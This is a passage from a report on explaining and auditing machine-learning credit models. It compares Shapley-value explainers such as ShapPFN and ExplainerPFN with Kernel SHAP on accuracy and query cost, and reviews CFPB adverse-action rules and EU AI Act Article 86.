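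The tests used fairly small models with public weights, the largest with eight billion parameters. For question answering, Butler and colleagues measured how well a masked prompt still predicted the model's original answer. This requires token probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide, so an outsider might be unable to repeat the procedure on a closed model even if they could pay for the calls.

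*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also questions whether people can use these explanations. One evaluation of SPEX compared the interactions it found with supporting facts that people had marked in the text. They had marked a simple set of words, not combinations of words, so the agreement reveals little about whether readers would understand the interactions.

### Models that output their own attributions

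Amortised explainers do most of their computation once, during training, and then explain each row with little further computation. ShapPFN, the model in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, outputs an attribution for every feature together with its prediction, which is the sum of these attributions and a base value.

During pretraining on 256,000 artificial tables, a penalty pushes the attributions towards Shapley values. Each training step samples some coalitions of features and fills in the absent features from random rows. The penalty grows when the average output for a coalition differs from the base value plus the attributions of the features present.

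On 14 datasets, ShapPFN took an average of 0.06 seconds to explain 50 rows, while Kernel SHAP took 610 seconds. Three datasets accounted for almost 90% of Kernel SHAP's total time, and its median time was about two minutes. The geometric mean speedup was 1,364-fold. ShapPFN's attributions agreed closely with Kernel SHAP's (R² = 0.96).

None of the 14 datasets had more than ten features, because Kernel SHAP would have taken too long on datasets with more. The artificial tables used in pretraining had only two to five features. The close agreement may not hold for a credit model with 20 or more features. An auditor could check by running Kernel SHAP on ten rows, which would cost $2,088 at the illustrative price.

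A version of ShapPFN trained without the penalty had an R² of only 0.18, even though its attributions also added up to the prediction. Adding up to the prediction is therefore no evidence that a model's own attributions are Shapley values. The penalty also uses marginal replacement values, so ShapPFN's attributions can depend on impossible applicants, as Kernel SHAP's do.

ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so to use it a lender would have to replace its current model with one that might be less accurate. Across a wider set of datasets, ShapPFN averaged 0.848, compared with 0.872 for TabPFN version 2 and 0.851 for a random forest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The built-in explanations did not cause the lower score, because a similar model trained without them also averaged 0.848.

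### Explanations without any new queries

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) built ExplainerPFN to estimate Shapley values from stored inputs and predictions alone. They created artificial tables from random cause-and-effect diagrams, trained a small neural network on each table, and computed that network's SHAP values. ExplainerPFN learned to predict these values from the tables and the networks' predictions. For a new table, it outputs the attributions most typical of similar data and predictions during pretraining.

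On 11 datasets with random forests as the models to explain, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's estimates and the forests' exact SHAP values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. On health-insurance data with only four features, the correlation was 0.32. ExplainerPFN found the direction of the effects there but exaggerated the importance of age. It also performs worse as the number of features grows.

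An auditor who can make only a few queries can instead compute SHAP values for some rows and use another model to predict them for the rest. With ten explained rows, TabPFN's predictions had a median correlation of 0.52. Fonseca and Stoyanovich claim that two rows can be enough for high accuracy, but their results for random forests don't support this. With two rows, TabPFN's correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.19, and the highest correlation for any of the three models they tried was 0.41.

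ExplainerPFN's main limitation is that stored predictions can't determine a model's attributions. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, and more training would not change this. ExplainerPFN would have to give all three loan models the same explanation, although their marginal values for income range from 0.3 to 30.6.

ExplainerPFN is instead designed to be "true to the data", as ExCIR and MCIR are in effect. An auditor can use such explanations to find columns that the predictions vary with and decide where to use a limited number of queries, but not to establish whether the model uses a forbidden column. The auditor also has to trust that the lender's records are complete and genuine, though repeating a few of the stored queries would help to check them.

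An auditor can test directly whether a model uses a forbidden column by changing only that column in 1,000 stored rows and querying the model again, which costs $1. If any score changes, and repeated queries on unchanged rows give stable scores, the model uses the column. If no score changes, the evidence is weaker, because the column might matter only for other applicants, or the lender's system might recognize artificial rows and treat them differently. The model might also rely on stand-ins for the column, as the retrained census network described earlier did for sex.

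### Legal duties to explain

US lenders must give reasons when they turn applicants down. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* describes a notice, due within 30 days, that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant of the right to request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interprets the rules as requiring reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them.

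According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a circular of 5 May 2026 advises that lenders using machine learning remain responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons, even when their models are complex. The CFPB had withdrawn many of its older guidance documents in May 2025, as the law firm Steptoe reports.

Explainers that can credit columns the model doesn't use, such as conditional SHAP or ExCIR, fit this standard poorly, so marginal SHAP is safer. The lender needs explanations only for rejected applicants. If it rejects 300 out of 1,000, Kernel SHAP costs $62,640 with the full background and $626 with a single baseline.

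A separate rule change affects audits for discrimination. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from its lending rules. CFPB's *Regulations and policy* explains that the agency no longer recognizes liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under these rules, evidence that a model uses the sex column itself therefore carries more weight than evidence that it treats the sexes differently through correlated columns, though the latter may still matter under other laws.

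Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the explanation must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", but the article does not specify which explainer to use. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if other EU law does not already provide the same right.

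The duty to explain a decision falls on whoever uses the system to make it. A lender that rents a model through a prediction service must therefore explain its own decisions, though it may have no better access to the model than an outside auditor.

It is less clear when applicants can rely on this right. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). An amending law adopted in July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, did not postpone Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for the category that includes credit scoring. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, an applicant refused credit before then may struggle to use it. For systems already in use by that date, the Act's high-risk rules generally apply only after a significant change in design.

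The same amending law lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent auditors and order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. Auditors with access to a model's trees or weights could use explainers that outsiders can't. These powers cover AI systems on very large online platforms and search engines, and many systems built on a company's own general-purpose model. They don't cover every system provided by banks, so an auditor of a bank's credit model may still have to query it through a prediction service.
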